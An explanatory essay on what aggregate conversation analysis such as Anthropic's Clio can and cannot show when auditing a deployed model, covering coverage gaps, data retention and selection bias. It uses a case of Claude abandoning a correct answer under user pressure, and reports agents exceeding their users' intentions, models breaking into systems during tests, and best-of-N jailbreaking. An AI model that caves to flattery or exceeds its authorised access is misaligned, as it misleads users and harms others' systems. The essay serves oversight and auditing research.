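# What aggregate usage statistics cannot show about a deployed AI model

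## How aggregate analysis of conversations works and what an audit asks of it

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of users' conversations, but these records are too large for staff to read and too private to publish. Population-level analysis avoids both problems by studying a model through totals and patterns across many conversations, without anyone reading the individual ones. A language model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and the developer publishes how large each group is and roughly what it contains.

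Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described one such system in detail in *Clio* (2024). The system's name is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

Most of the tool's output describes users, such as how many write code or want help with an essay. An audit instead examines whether the model behaves as its developer claims, on behalf of people who will rely on the answer. Usage statistics appeal to auditors because they come from real use and cover a million conversations, where a test might cover a few hundred. How much an auditor can conclude from them depends on how conversations are turned into published totals.

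### One conversation through the pipeline

In an invented case, a bakery owner named Marta learns that her landlord plans to raise the rent halfway through her lease. She pastes the lease into Claude and asks whether he may do that. Claude correctly answers that the lease fixes the rent until it ends. When Marta objects that her cousin thinks otherwise, Claude apologizes and drops its answer. At her request, it then drafts a letter that accepts the increase and asks to delay it by two months.

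Clio begins with a random sample of conversations. To get a general picture of how people use Claude, Tamkin and colleagues sampled one million conversations from eight days in October 2024. The sample came from the free and individual paid versions of the Claude.ai website and excluded business customers. Suppose it includes Marta.

The next step extracts facets. A facet is a question answered, or an attribute computed, for every conversation in the sample. A short program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. Others require reading the transcript, and the 2024 system used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap Claude model, for those. It received the transcript with a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" and an instruction to answer in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. For Marta, the answer might be that the user wants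 a letter to a landlord about a rent increase. That correctly describes her request but leaves out the cousin. It also leaves out Claude's change of mind, which is the one thing in the exchange that an auditor would care about.

A different question would have kept more of Marta's conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which documents the newer form of the tool, gives "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" as an example of a facet. The system tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. Only open-ended answers, like the description of Marta's request, go on to the grouping stage.

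To group the summaries by similarity, a second, much smaller model turns each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get similar coordinates, even when they share few words. The k-means algorithm then sorts these points into k groups. It places k centers among the points, assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. These steps reduce the sum of squared distances Σ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖², where xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the center nearest to it. Each group is a cluster, a set of conversations whose machine-written summaries are similar.

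K-means assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, however poorly it fits. The analyst chooses k, the number of clusters, so the data alone do not determine where one cluster ends and the next begins. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clean gaps, and Anthropic warns users of the 2026 data that two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters.

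Before anyone sees a cluster, it must pass the aggregation threshold, which sets a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts. If the minimums were 100 conversations and 50 accounts, Marta's cluster of 400 conversations from 380 people would pass. A cluster of 400 conversations from three people would fail, because its description could expose those three. In the 2026 version, Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to pass alone, so a published cluster may combine distinct activities.

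A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels each surviving cluster. It reads 50 summaries drawn at random from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbors. In a cluster of 400, Marta's summary has a one-in-eight chance of being among the 50, and the 350 conversations that aren't drawn don't affect the label. The name might be "Draft letters to landlords about rent and leases".

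The same model then rates each label for privacy on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies no one). A label that mentioned bakery owners in one town would score low, and the system would remove the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. By this scale, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. These empirical results fall short of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record. Tamkin and colleagues judged such guarantees hard to apply to free text. *Urania* (2025) presents a pipeline that has this guarantee and reports that none of the earlier summarize-and-cluster methods it surveyed did.

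In the last step, Claude organizes the clusters into a hierarchy. Because a run can yield thousands of clusters, Claude proposes broader headings, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting heading, and repeats this one level up. "Draft letters to landlords about rent and leases" might sit under "Help with housing problems", and that under "Assist with legal and administrative matters". Published charts usually show the top level. In the October 2024 sample, the largest heading was "Web and mobile application development", with just over 10% of conversations.

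Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, so a developer can afford to repeat it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) explains that by 2026 the company was sampling some conversations every day for its economic research, whereas earlier editions had relied on seven-day samples. More frequent sampling shows changes over time in finer detail, but it does not recover what the facet question left out of Marta's conversation.

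### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic operates the system in two ways, and an argument about its blind spots goes wrong quickly if it mixes them up.

A research run follows the process described above, including the thresholds and the privacy check, and outputs labels and counts. No one opens the conversations, not even the Anthropic staff who designed the study. The charts and datasets Anthropic publishes come from research runs, as did the data three outside research groups received in 2026.

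Safety runs are for the staff who enforce Anthropic's usage rules. Anthropic calls the tool they use "a different version of Clio" in its customer help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Tamkin and colleagues describe the differences. Safety runs drop the aggregation thresholds and the privacy check on clusters. A small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts and, where a cluster looks suspicious, read the conversations. Safety runs can also include some of the traffic that software developers send directly to Claude, which the research results published in 2024 excluded. Staff can narrow the sample before clustering. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Claude classified each conversation by whether it related to US politics or voting, and Clio then clustered the ones that did.

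The common complaints that a threshold hides small groups and that nobody can check a label against the conversation behind it therefore apply only to research runs. In a safety run, a model still does the first reading and can misread, and both kinds of run exclude accounts whose contracts forbid Anthropic to store their data.

The safety mode has fewer blind spots than the research mode, but its results stay inside Anthropic. Outsiders learn about safety runs from the cases Anthropic chooses to describe, and anyone who works from the published statistics is subject to every limit of the research mode. A defender of the method can fairly say that Anthropic knows more than its charts show. That supports trust in Anthropic's internal monitoring, but it doesn't give outsiders evidence they can examine.

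### What the method does well

The strongest published result came from a safety run. Anthropic reports that in late September 2024, Clio identified a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. Analysts saw one large cluster in which many different accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually. Asking for keywords is ordinary marketing work, so a reviewer who read any one of them, or any ten from unrelated dates, would have had no reason to investigate. The violation was the coordination among accounts, which could be seen only by looking at many conversations together. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them.

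Tamkin and colleagues also report finding accounts that shared one elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their format enough to evade a search for matching strings, but Clio caught them because it compares meanings. Anthropic's investigators continued to use Clio, and *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) lists it among their techniques, along with classifiers (models trained to flag one kind of content) and a related summarizing method.

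These cases show that aggregation can reveal abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. It is still unclear how reliably it does so, because the number of networks caught doesn't tell us how many were missed. Anthropic has a reason to keep its detection reliability vague. Tamkin and colleagues withhold their values of k because an attacker could use them to work out how much traffic a coordinated operation can generate before it forms its own cluster.

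The other strength of aggregate analysis is that it can reveal uses no test designer thought of, because the clusters form around whatever people bring to the model. Anthropic's analysts found groups of users who wanted their dreams interpreted, who were preparing for disasters, or who asked Claude to count the r's in "strawberry". Some discoveries had practical use. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's ratings of each cluster with those of Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They found that the classifiers often flagged requests for help with a résumé and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it.

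### Five claims an audit might want

An auditor suspects that Claude gives up correct answers when a user objects. This claim can mean at least five different things, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

An occurrence claim holds that the behavior happened at least once in the traffic. It is the most modest of the five claims, and a single verified transcript proves it. A list of common uses can still fail to support it, even when the behavior is frequent. Suppose Clio sorts a million conversations by request into 2,500 clusters of 400 each, and Claude abandons a correct answer in 2% of conversations, evenly spread. That makes 20,000 cases, about eight per cluster, but no cluster will be named for the behavior because the clusters group conversations by what the user wanted. A facet aimed at the model's conduct would work better, and might produce a cluster called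 "Assistant abandoned a correct answer after the user objected". But a model would have written both that label and the summaries it was based on, and Anthropic tells readers of its data to treat cluster names as interpretations of the conversations. The label would be a good reason to investigate, but to prove the claim, someone has to open a conversation, which a research run does not allow, or reproduce the behavior with the same model.

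A prevalence claim gives the true share of conversations in which the behavior occurs. It needs a stated population and period, a sample that represents them, and a labeler with a known recall (the share of true cases it catches) and false positive rate (the share of other cases it wrongly flags). For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly. For others, they sampled individual replies by Claude and kept one per conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. Suppose half of all conversations contain two replies and half contain twenty, and that Claude abandons a correct answer in 1% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones. Sampling conversations directly puts the prevalence at 5.5%. A small sample of replies includes each long conversation about ten times as often as each short one, so the figure becomes (1 × 1% + 10 × 10%) / 11, or about 9.2%, even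 if the labeler reads every conversation to the end and makes no mistakes. Both figures are correct, but the first counts every conversation equally and the second weights conversations by their number of replies. In practice, when the system samples replies, it passes on the transcript only up to the sampled reply. If it samples Claude's first answer to Marta, the labeler gets a correct answer and nothing after it.

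Cluster sizes are a poor measure of prevalence. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed-category classifiers and using open-ended clusters only to show what each category contains.

An absence claim holds that the behavior does not occur, and it is the claim readers most easily infer by accident when they see nothing alarming in a chart. But a behavior can be missing from a list of clusters because it never happened, because it happened too rarely to pass the threshold, because the labeler described it as something else, or because it happened in traffic that the sample excluded. The published list looks the same in all four cases. Proving strict absence would require a reliable reading of every conversation. Sampling can support a weaker claim, that the behavior occurs in fewer than some stated share of conversations, if the auditor knows how often the labeler would have caught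 it. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the absence" of a behavior.

An explanation claim states why the behavior occurs. Claude may have dropped its answer because training rewarded agreement, because it took the cousin's opinion as new evidence about the law, or because it lost track of the clause in a long lease. All three would produce the same transcript and the same tally. Totals can show that two things go together, but even a larger sample can't show that one causes the other. In June 2026, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage data and found that people who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Delegating might make people optimistic, or optimistic people might delegate more. Anthropic's researchers adjusted for how long each person had used Claude, as a rough measure of enthusiasm,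 and the estimates hardly changed, but they still could not rule out the second explanation. To explain Marta's case, an auditor would want to rerun the conversation many times, varying only whether the objection comes from a cousin, comes from a lawyer, or includes a quotation from the lease that really does support it. That would identify what triggers the behavior, but not the process inside the model that produces it.

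A disposition claim is about what the model would do across situations, including ones that don't occur in the sample. Let wₛ be the share of conversations that involve situation s, and qₛ the rate at which the model shows the behavior in that situation. The prevalence is then p = Σ wₛqₛ, an average weighted by how often users create each situation, so it depends on the users as well as the model. Suppose 99% of conversations are relaxed, with a rate of 0.1%, and 1% involve a user who insists, with a rate of 20%. Overall prevalence is about 0.3%, which looks harmless. If a company then uses the same model to handle customer disputes, where half of all users insist, prevalence rises to about 10% even though the model hasn't changed. Where wₛ is zero, the traffic contains no information about qₛ unless the auditor has independent grounds for thinking that the new situation resembles one already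 in the sample.

Testers can learn about situations that users have not yet created only by creating them, either with test questions written in advance or through red-teaming, in which they deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. But testers try only the situations that occur to them, which is the strongest argument for including population-level analysis in an audit. Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as a complement to such tests. For example, a cluster of conversations in which tenants argue with Claude about their leases could help a tester choose which situation to build next, even if the cluster did not show how Claude had handled the argument.

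## Traffic excluded by contract, product or retention rule

Marta's conversation could enter Anthropic's sample because she used the Claude.ai website on a personal plan. If her landlord's management company had asked the same model about the same lease through its own software, the published Clio research could not have included that exchange, however many conversations it sampled. Coverage, the share of a model's traffic that can enter the sample, depends on which product the customer bought, the terms of the contract, and whether the developer keeps the text long enough to analyze it.

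### What each study left out

The results that Tamkin and colleagues published exclude business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who uses the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. They also exclude customers with zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which the developer does not store prompts or responses after processing them. The researchers say they made the exclusion because the paper studies individual use, and it does no harm for that purpose. An auditor who wants to know how Claude behaves for everyone who relies on it would also need data on the excluded customers.

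The 2026 pilot with three outside research groups had nearly the same exclusions. According to Anthropic, groups at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received results from about 250,000 conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All the conversations came from the Free, Pro and Max plans for individuals, so METR's data excluded programmers whose employers pay for Claude Code through an Enterprise plan or the API. The Claude Code sample was further limited to people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

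In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to test whether replaying old conversations with a new model predicts how it will misbehave after release. Their main experiments included only users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and excluded employees, Enterprise customers, the API, OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history. The researchers also excluded every conversation with an attached file, because their software could not process attachments. They describe their rates as most representative of a "filtered slice of production traffic".

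Some of these limits are choices, since the method can cover business use even though the studies above did not. Anthropic's Economic Index, its research series on AI and work, has analyzed API transcripts, and Anthropic's safety runs can include some API traffic.

Other traffic never reaches the developer's storage. Anthropic's developer documentation page *API and data retention* lists who processes the data on each channel. Anthropic processes it on its own API, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud service), Microsoft Foundry, and one of two versions of Claude on Google Cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google Cloud version that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data under its own retention rules. Anthropic cannot sample text that stays with Amazon or Google for its research.

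Under the standard zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, ordinary API requests leave no stored text, but batch jobs and uploaded files do, because those features need storage. Anthropic may also keep exchanges for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, even when the customer has ZDR. The stored text from such a customer therefore comes only from certain features or flagged exchanges, which makes it a poor basis for estimating prevalence.

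Usage statistics can also omit developers' own use of their models. Williams and colleagues removed employee traffic from their main experiments, although a separate one simulated OpenAI's internal use of agents, models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. Anthropic defined its pilot sample by plan, which excludes test runs made through the API but would include an employee's personal Pro account unless another filter removed it. Test runs can contain the behavior an auditor is looking for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and a sample of consumer plans would not contain those sessions.

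### What missing traffic does to an estimate

Let c be the coverage, p₁ the rate of some behavior in the covered traffic, and p₀ its rate in the excluded traffic. The overall rate is p = c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀. If we know nothing about the excluded traffic, p₀ could be anything from 0 to 1, so p lies between c·p₁ and c·p₁ + (1 − c). These limits are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, who developed them for data with missing outcomes.

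Suppose a developer covers 40% of its traffic and finds that the model abandons a correct answer in 0.1% of the covered conversations. If this never happens elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.4 × 0.1%, or 0.04%. If it happens in every other conversation the developer doesn't cover, the overall rate is 60.04%. The gap between these bounds always equals the uncovered share of traffic, so a larger sample of covered traffic doesn't narrow it. With a million covered conversations and a perfect labeler, random sampling error would be about 0.006 percentage points in either direction, while the missing traffic adds 60 points of uncertainty. To lower the upper bound to 1% through coverage alone, the developer would have to cover about 99.1% of its traffic.

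A rate of 60% is implausible because it would require the model to give in to every business user. But the worst case is plausible for parts of the excluded traffic, because API customers write standing instructions for the model, and one instruction can produce a behavior in nearly all of a customer's traffic. If a sales company that accounts for 5% of all traffic tells the model never to contradict a caller, it could raise the overall rate by as much as five percentage points.

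The value of c also depends on what the developer counts, so a coverage figure is ambiguous unless its unit is stated. If traffic consists of 40 consumer conversations of ten replies each and 60 API jobs, and only the conversations are covered, coverage is 40% when counted by conversation or job. Counted by reply, coverage is 87% (400 of 460) if every API job is a single reply, but about 6% (400 of 6,400) if every job runs an agent that writes a reply at each of a hundred steps.

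The same formula works for small gaps. Before handing over the pilot results, Anthropic redacted or removed clusters that held 4.28% of the conversations in Stanford's run. This can widen the range for any behavior Stanford's researchers counted from the clusters by at most 4.28 percentage points. Readers can calculate this limit because Anthropic published the percentage.

An auditor can avoid the bounds by making a narrower claim. A rate "among Claude.ai conversations on the Free, Pro and Max plans in April and May 2026" excludes business traffic, so it requires no assumption about that traffic. Such a rate is useful to someone in Marta's position but much less useful to a hospital that plans to build on the API. It also becomes inaccurate once somebody shortens it to a rate "for Claude".

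### Assumptions that narrow the range

Any tighter range for the whole model requires an assumption about the excluded traffic. Anyone who quotes a consumer figure for the whole model assumes, usually without noticing, that the excluded traffic has the same rate as the covered traffic. In the example, that assumption replaces a range of 60 percentage points with a single figure of 0.1%. A developer could check the assumption by running the same labeler on a random sample of API conversations from customers whose contracts allow it.

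The auditor could more cautiously assume that the two rates differ by no more than some factor. If the excluded traffic has between a tenth of the covered rate and ten times that rate, the overall figure lies between 0.046% and 0.64%. The auditor then has to justify the factor of ten, for example by comparing groups within the sample, such as Free and Max users, or English and Japanese conversations. If the rate never varies by more than a factor of three among dozens of groups, a factor of ten looks more than wide enough. But these groups are all consumers, and an automated business process may differ from any of them by more than they differ from each other.

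An auditor can sometimes argue that a behavior is more or less common in the excluded traffic than in the covered traffic. If the excluded traffic is no worse, the overall rate lies between 0.04% and 0.1%. This is plausible for abandoned answers in much of the API traffic, because a program that sends one request and takes one reply never sends an objection. Unauthorized actions by agents are probably more common in the excluded traffic, because business customers often connect the model to databases and other systems, which gives it more opportunities to do damage than a chat about a lease. If the excluded traffic is at least as bad, the range becomes 0.1% to 60.04%. The auditor has to make the argument separately for each behavior, and can test it by giving the model realistic business tasks and counting how often the behavior occurs.

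The most informative assumption is that the rate depends only on the kind of task. Suppose the model abandons a correct answer in 0.05% of short exchanges and 0.3% of long ones, and that 80% of covered conversations are short. The rate in covered conversations is then 0.1%, as observed. If only 30% of the excluded conversations are short, their rate should be 0.225%, and the overall rate 0.175%. For this calculation the developer needs the mix of tasks in the excluded traffic, which it may partly know without reading the conversations. The OpenAI developer documentation, for example, distinguishes customers' content from the usage statistics and billing data that the company collects to run the service. To check the assumption, the developer could use consumer data to predict the rate among API customers whose text it does hold, then compare the prediction with the measured rate.

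None of these checks directly covers zero-retention customers, but those customers can check their own traffic. For example, a bank that keeps its own transcripts can use them to answer the same question and publish only the totals.

### The retention dispute of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic restricted zero data retention (ZDR), an established option for business customers. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June 9 on every platform that offered them. The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. To use the new models, organizations with ZDR had to turn on retention for at least one workspace.

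Anthropic's reason was that some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request the model should refuse, hoping one will work. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A filter that checks each request and then discards it cannot detect that one person has tried 300 times. Stolen passwords pose a similar problem, because the thief's requests may look ordinary until someone compares them with the account's usual activity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations, documented by Anthropic, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the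 next.

A developer could detect best-of-N jailbreaking, the crudest of these attacks, by keeping a running count of near-identical blocked requests for each account, without storing a month of transcripts. That count would miss a campaign that spreads dissimilar tasks over several accounts, because the developer would have to know in advance what to count. The argument for storing text is therefore sound, but it doesn't establish how long the text should be kept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection requires 30 days.

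Many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, each additional company that holds their data obliges them to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They did not object to human review of alerts, as long as their own trained and cleared staff did it.

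The privacy case goes beyond compliance work, because a thief can steal stored text and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, a court made the company keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said its ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data. The people with most to lose are often third parties who had no say in the choice of AI developer, such as a patient whose records a hospital puts into a prompt. Under the June rule, none of Anthropic's staff could read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers could do so only through a controlled process, and a tamper-proof log recorded each instance. Those controls offer much less protection against a court order than against a curious employee.

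The rule also prevented at least one outside measurement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because retention would have exposed its private questions. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

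OpenAI, by contrast, said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) that it would continue to offer zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible API customers. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. However, according to its developer documentation, OpenAI may withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers after notifying them in writing. Depending on the terms it then applies, it either stores the text in encrypted logs that staff can review only if the law requires it, or keeps flagged text that staff may read.

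In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. By Anthropic's reasoning about stored data, the company could not link those customers' sessions for weeks or months. The public beta opened on November 23. The 30-day retention requirement remained, but customers could meet it by storing the text in their own cloud accounts.

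### Who holds the logs and who sees the alerts

Under EFS, the customer holds the stored text and the encryption keys. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic software run by the cloud service performs occasional 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks. When the software finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can look up the conversations in its own storage.

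Accounts differ on what reaches Anthropic. In September, the company said that flags would go directly to the customer, whose staff would handle them. In November, Turow said that Anthropic would also receive an alert, but without access to the related data. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the entire data flow stays within its environment. Anthropic may therefore learn less from those channels.

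Under OpenAI's design, the text can stay on infrastructure the customer controls or, in an option still under development in August, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Either way, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the underlying text if it wants to appeal.

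| Arrangement | Where the text is after processing | Who can read it | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ZDR at Anthropic | Nowhere, apart from flagged text and other exceptions | Nobody, apart from those exceptions | Results of checks on single requests |
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic's servers, or Amazon's or Google's for some channels, for 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers | Patterns across requests, and the text where reviewers have access |
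| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | The customer's staff | An alert without the related text |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | The customer's staff | The category and severity of an alert |

Customers still have to trust the developer's software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that a promise about what employees can see differs from a promise about what systems can see, because the scanning program must decrypt the text to read it. When the article appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

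### Misuse detection without population statistics

Both systems restore the ability to link sessions, but as the companies describe them, neither provides the population statistics that an audit of the model would need. Suppose a bank sends a million requests in a month and the software raises 12 alerts. The developer learns the number of alerts and perhaps what kind of misuse each one suggested. It doesn't know how many were false alarms unless the bank tells it, or how many cases the software missed. The software also doesn't scan for abandoned answers, so p₀ for that behavior is as uncertain as before, and the range still runs from 0.04% to 60.04%.

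EFS does look for one type of conduct by the model itself. According to Help Net Security, it can flag agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software vulnerability to enter an internal database. A verified case would prove that this had happened at least once. But the evidence would be in the customer's storage, and a bank whose agent had broken into the bank's database would have little reason to publicize it.

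Simple population statistics require less storage than misuse detection. Automated filters already check individual requests from ZDR customers as they arrive. An API request in an ordinary chat usually contains the whole conversation so far, so the same step could check, for example, whether the assistant abandoned a correct answer, update a tally, and discard the text. Under EFS, a program in the customer's cloud account could do the same with the stored transcripts and send back only totals. Either approach would give the developer an estimate of p₀ for behaviors that a labeler can recognize in a single transcript. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which Metz describes as hiding prompts and responses from the company even during processing. Under private inference, the counting would have to happen on the customer's side.

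Customers could reasonably object to such a tally, because they agreed to a scan for serious misuse, and counting the model's errors would be a new use of their data. Only their own staff could check the labels against the transcripts. The totals might also reveal something about a customer, since one large company can dominate a category of business traffic. Anthropic considers it a harm if published data link an identifiable organization to a non-public activity, such as unannounced product plans. When privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one of the pilot's clusters to a popular open-source project, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that a company's private tool could be exposed in the same way, partly because the studies contained no business data, a protection that would be lost if business traffic were added.

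A developer could ask customers for consent, offer them a high aggregation threshold, and let them inspect the totals before release, but some would still refuse. If those customers accounted for 20% of all traffic, the worst-case range would be 20 percentage points wide even with perfect figures for everyone else.

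## Selection bias in the traffic that remains

If a developer draws a random sample from the traffic it can cover and a labeler reads every sampled conversation without error, the resulting rate is accurate for that traffic. It still may not reflect how the model treats other people, because users create the situations in which the model behaves well or badly. In the formula p = Σ wₛqₛ, random sampling gets the situation shares wₛ right only for the sampled traffic. Selection bias is the error that arises when those shares differ systematically from the shares in the traffic of interest.

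The shares depend on who chooses the platform, who agrees to share data, which requests people give up on, and what the product's interface encourages them to ask.

### Who chooses the platform

Researchers outside the AI companies often rely on two public datasets. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to have them published in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both and found a different mix of uses from the one on Claude.ai. Coding was common in all three, but WildChat contained a large number of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and LMSYS contained many attempts to test a model's limits, including a large cluster named "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content".

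A rate of harmful replies measured on LMSYS would probably overstate the rate for the same model on Claude.ai, because more LMSYS visitors are trying to provoke it. It is unknown whether LMSYS would overstate or understate the rate of abandoned answers, because some testers object to a correct answer to see whether the model gives in, while others compare two replies and leave.

The datasets also differ in ways that are hard to see. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven public datasets a conversation came from. The classifier saw only the users' messages, with giveaways such as privacy placeholders removed. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

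Whether a dataset looks skewed depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic describes WildChat as more casual and creative than Claude traffic. But *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 61.1% of WildChat's Australian conversations as work-related, while OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT worldwide was 37.3%. Nationality alone doesn't explain the gap, because WildChat's American and British conversations also exceeded the worldwide figure, at 51.0% and 40.9%. Ma and colleagues caution that the two sources differ in period, users and procedure, so the gap has several causes.

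WildChat also changed over time. Among its Australian conversations, the share devoted to self-expression, which includes greetings, role play and personal reflection, rose from under 10% in most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people were broadening their use of ChatGPT, but some of the rise could come from software. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops, leaves out all WildChat conversations from September 2024 onward to avoid most of the non-conversational activity, such as templated prompts.

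Even a dataset of real histories can be unrepresentative because of who is eligible to contribute. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, who contributed more than 400 conversations each, compared with an average of about 1.8 per user in WildChat. But volunteers needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, so the dataset excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT and gave up.

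This mismatch caused a problem in Anthropic's 2026 pilot. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the machine's answers against the text, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. For instance, a question that works for sorting short stories might have no sensible answer for a debugging session. Testing on public data can expose a badly worded question, but it can't establish that a question will work on the developer's own traffic.

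### Who agrees to share data

The default setting for model training partly determines how much the opt-in condition distorts METR's Claude Code sample. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, reports that as of September 2025 Anthropic used consumers' data for training unless they opted out, and OpenAI did the same for its free and Plus users. The users counted as consenting can therefore include many who never opened the settings page.

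Consent may also reflect convenience. *“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?* (2023) reports that some interviewees let OpenAI train on their conversations because the visible way to opt out also switched off their chat history. OpenAI had another opt-out form that let people keep their history, but linked to it from a help article. This design gave people who valued their old conversations a reason to stay in the data. Some participants wanted to decide separately for each conversation, which would introduce selection within one person's use as well as between people.

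The direction of this bias is unknown. People with a painful legal dispute might opt out, which would remove the long arguments in which Claude is most likely to abandon a correct answer and make the measured rate too low. The rate would be too high if most of those who opt out are programmers with short technical questions. Anthropic mentions the opt-in condition only for the Claude Code sample, so it may be able to measure the rate separately for Claude.ai users who did and didn't agree to model training, and publish the difference.

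Some comparisons are unaffected by this bias. Anthropic chose a sampling period that included a Claude release so that METR could compare usage before and after it. If consenting users save 20% more time than others with both the old and the new model, that difference cancels out of the ratio between the two models' time savings. The ratio is still biased if people give the new model different work. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time, but part of that gain could come from the tasks users chose for them.

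### Requests that disappear

A model's responses also affect which users try again. Suppose 1,000 people each make a prohibited request in one week, and the model complies with 100 and refuses 900. The next week, all 100 return with the wording that worked, while only a fifth of the others try again, and the model refuses those 180 as before. It now complies with 100 of 280 prohibited requests, so its compliance rate has risen from 10% to about 36% although the model hasn't changed. If there are a million conversations each week, the share in which the model complies with a prohibited request stays at 0.01%, while the share that contain one falls from 0.1% to 0.028%. Depending on which rate the developer published, an auditor could conclude that the model had become less safe, that its safety hadn't changed, or that users were better behaved.

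By contrast, if staff ban the 100 people whose wording worked, the measured compliance rate drops to zero, but the model would still comply if someone else found the same wording. Removals like those that followed Clio's discoveries protect the public, but they also make later statistics a poorer guide to what the model would do without enforcement. If a developer also excludes banned accounts when it samples older traffic, the sample omits the cases that led to the bans.

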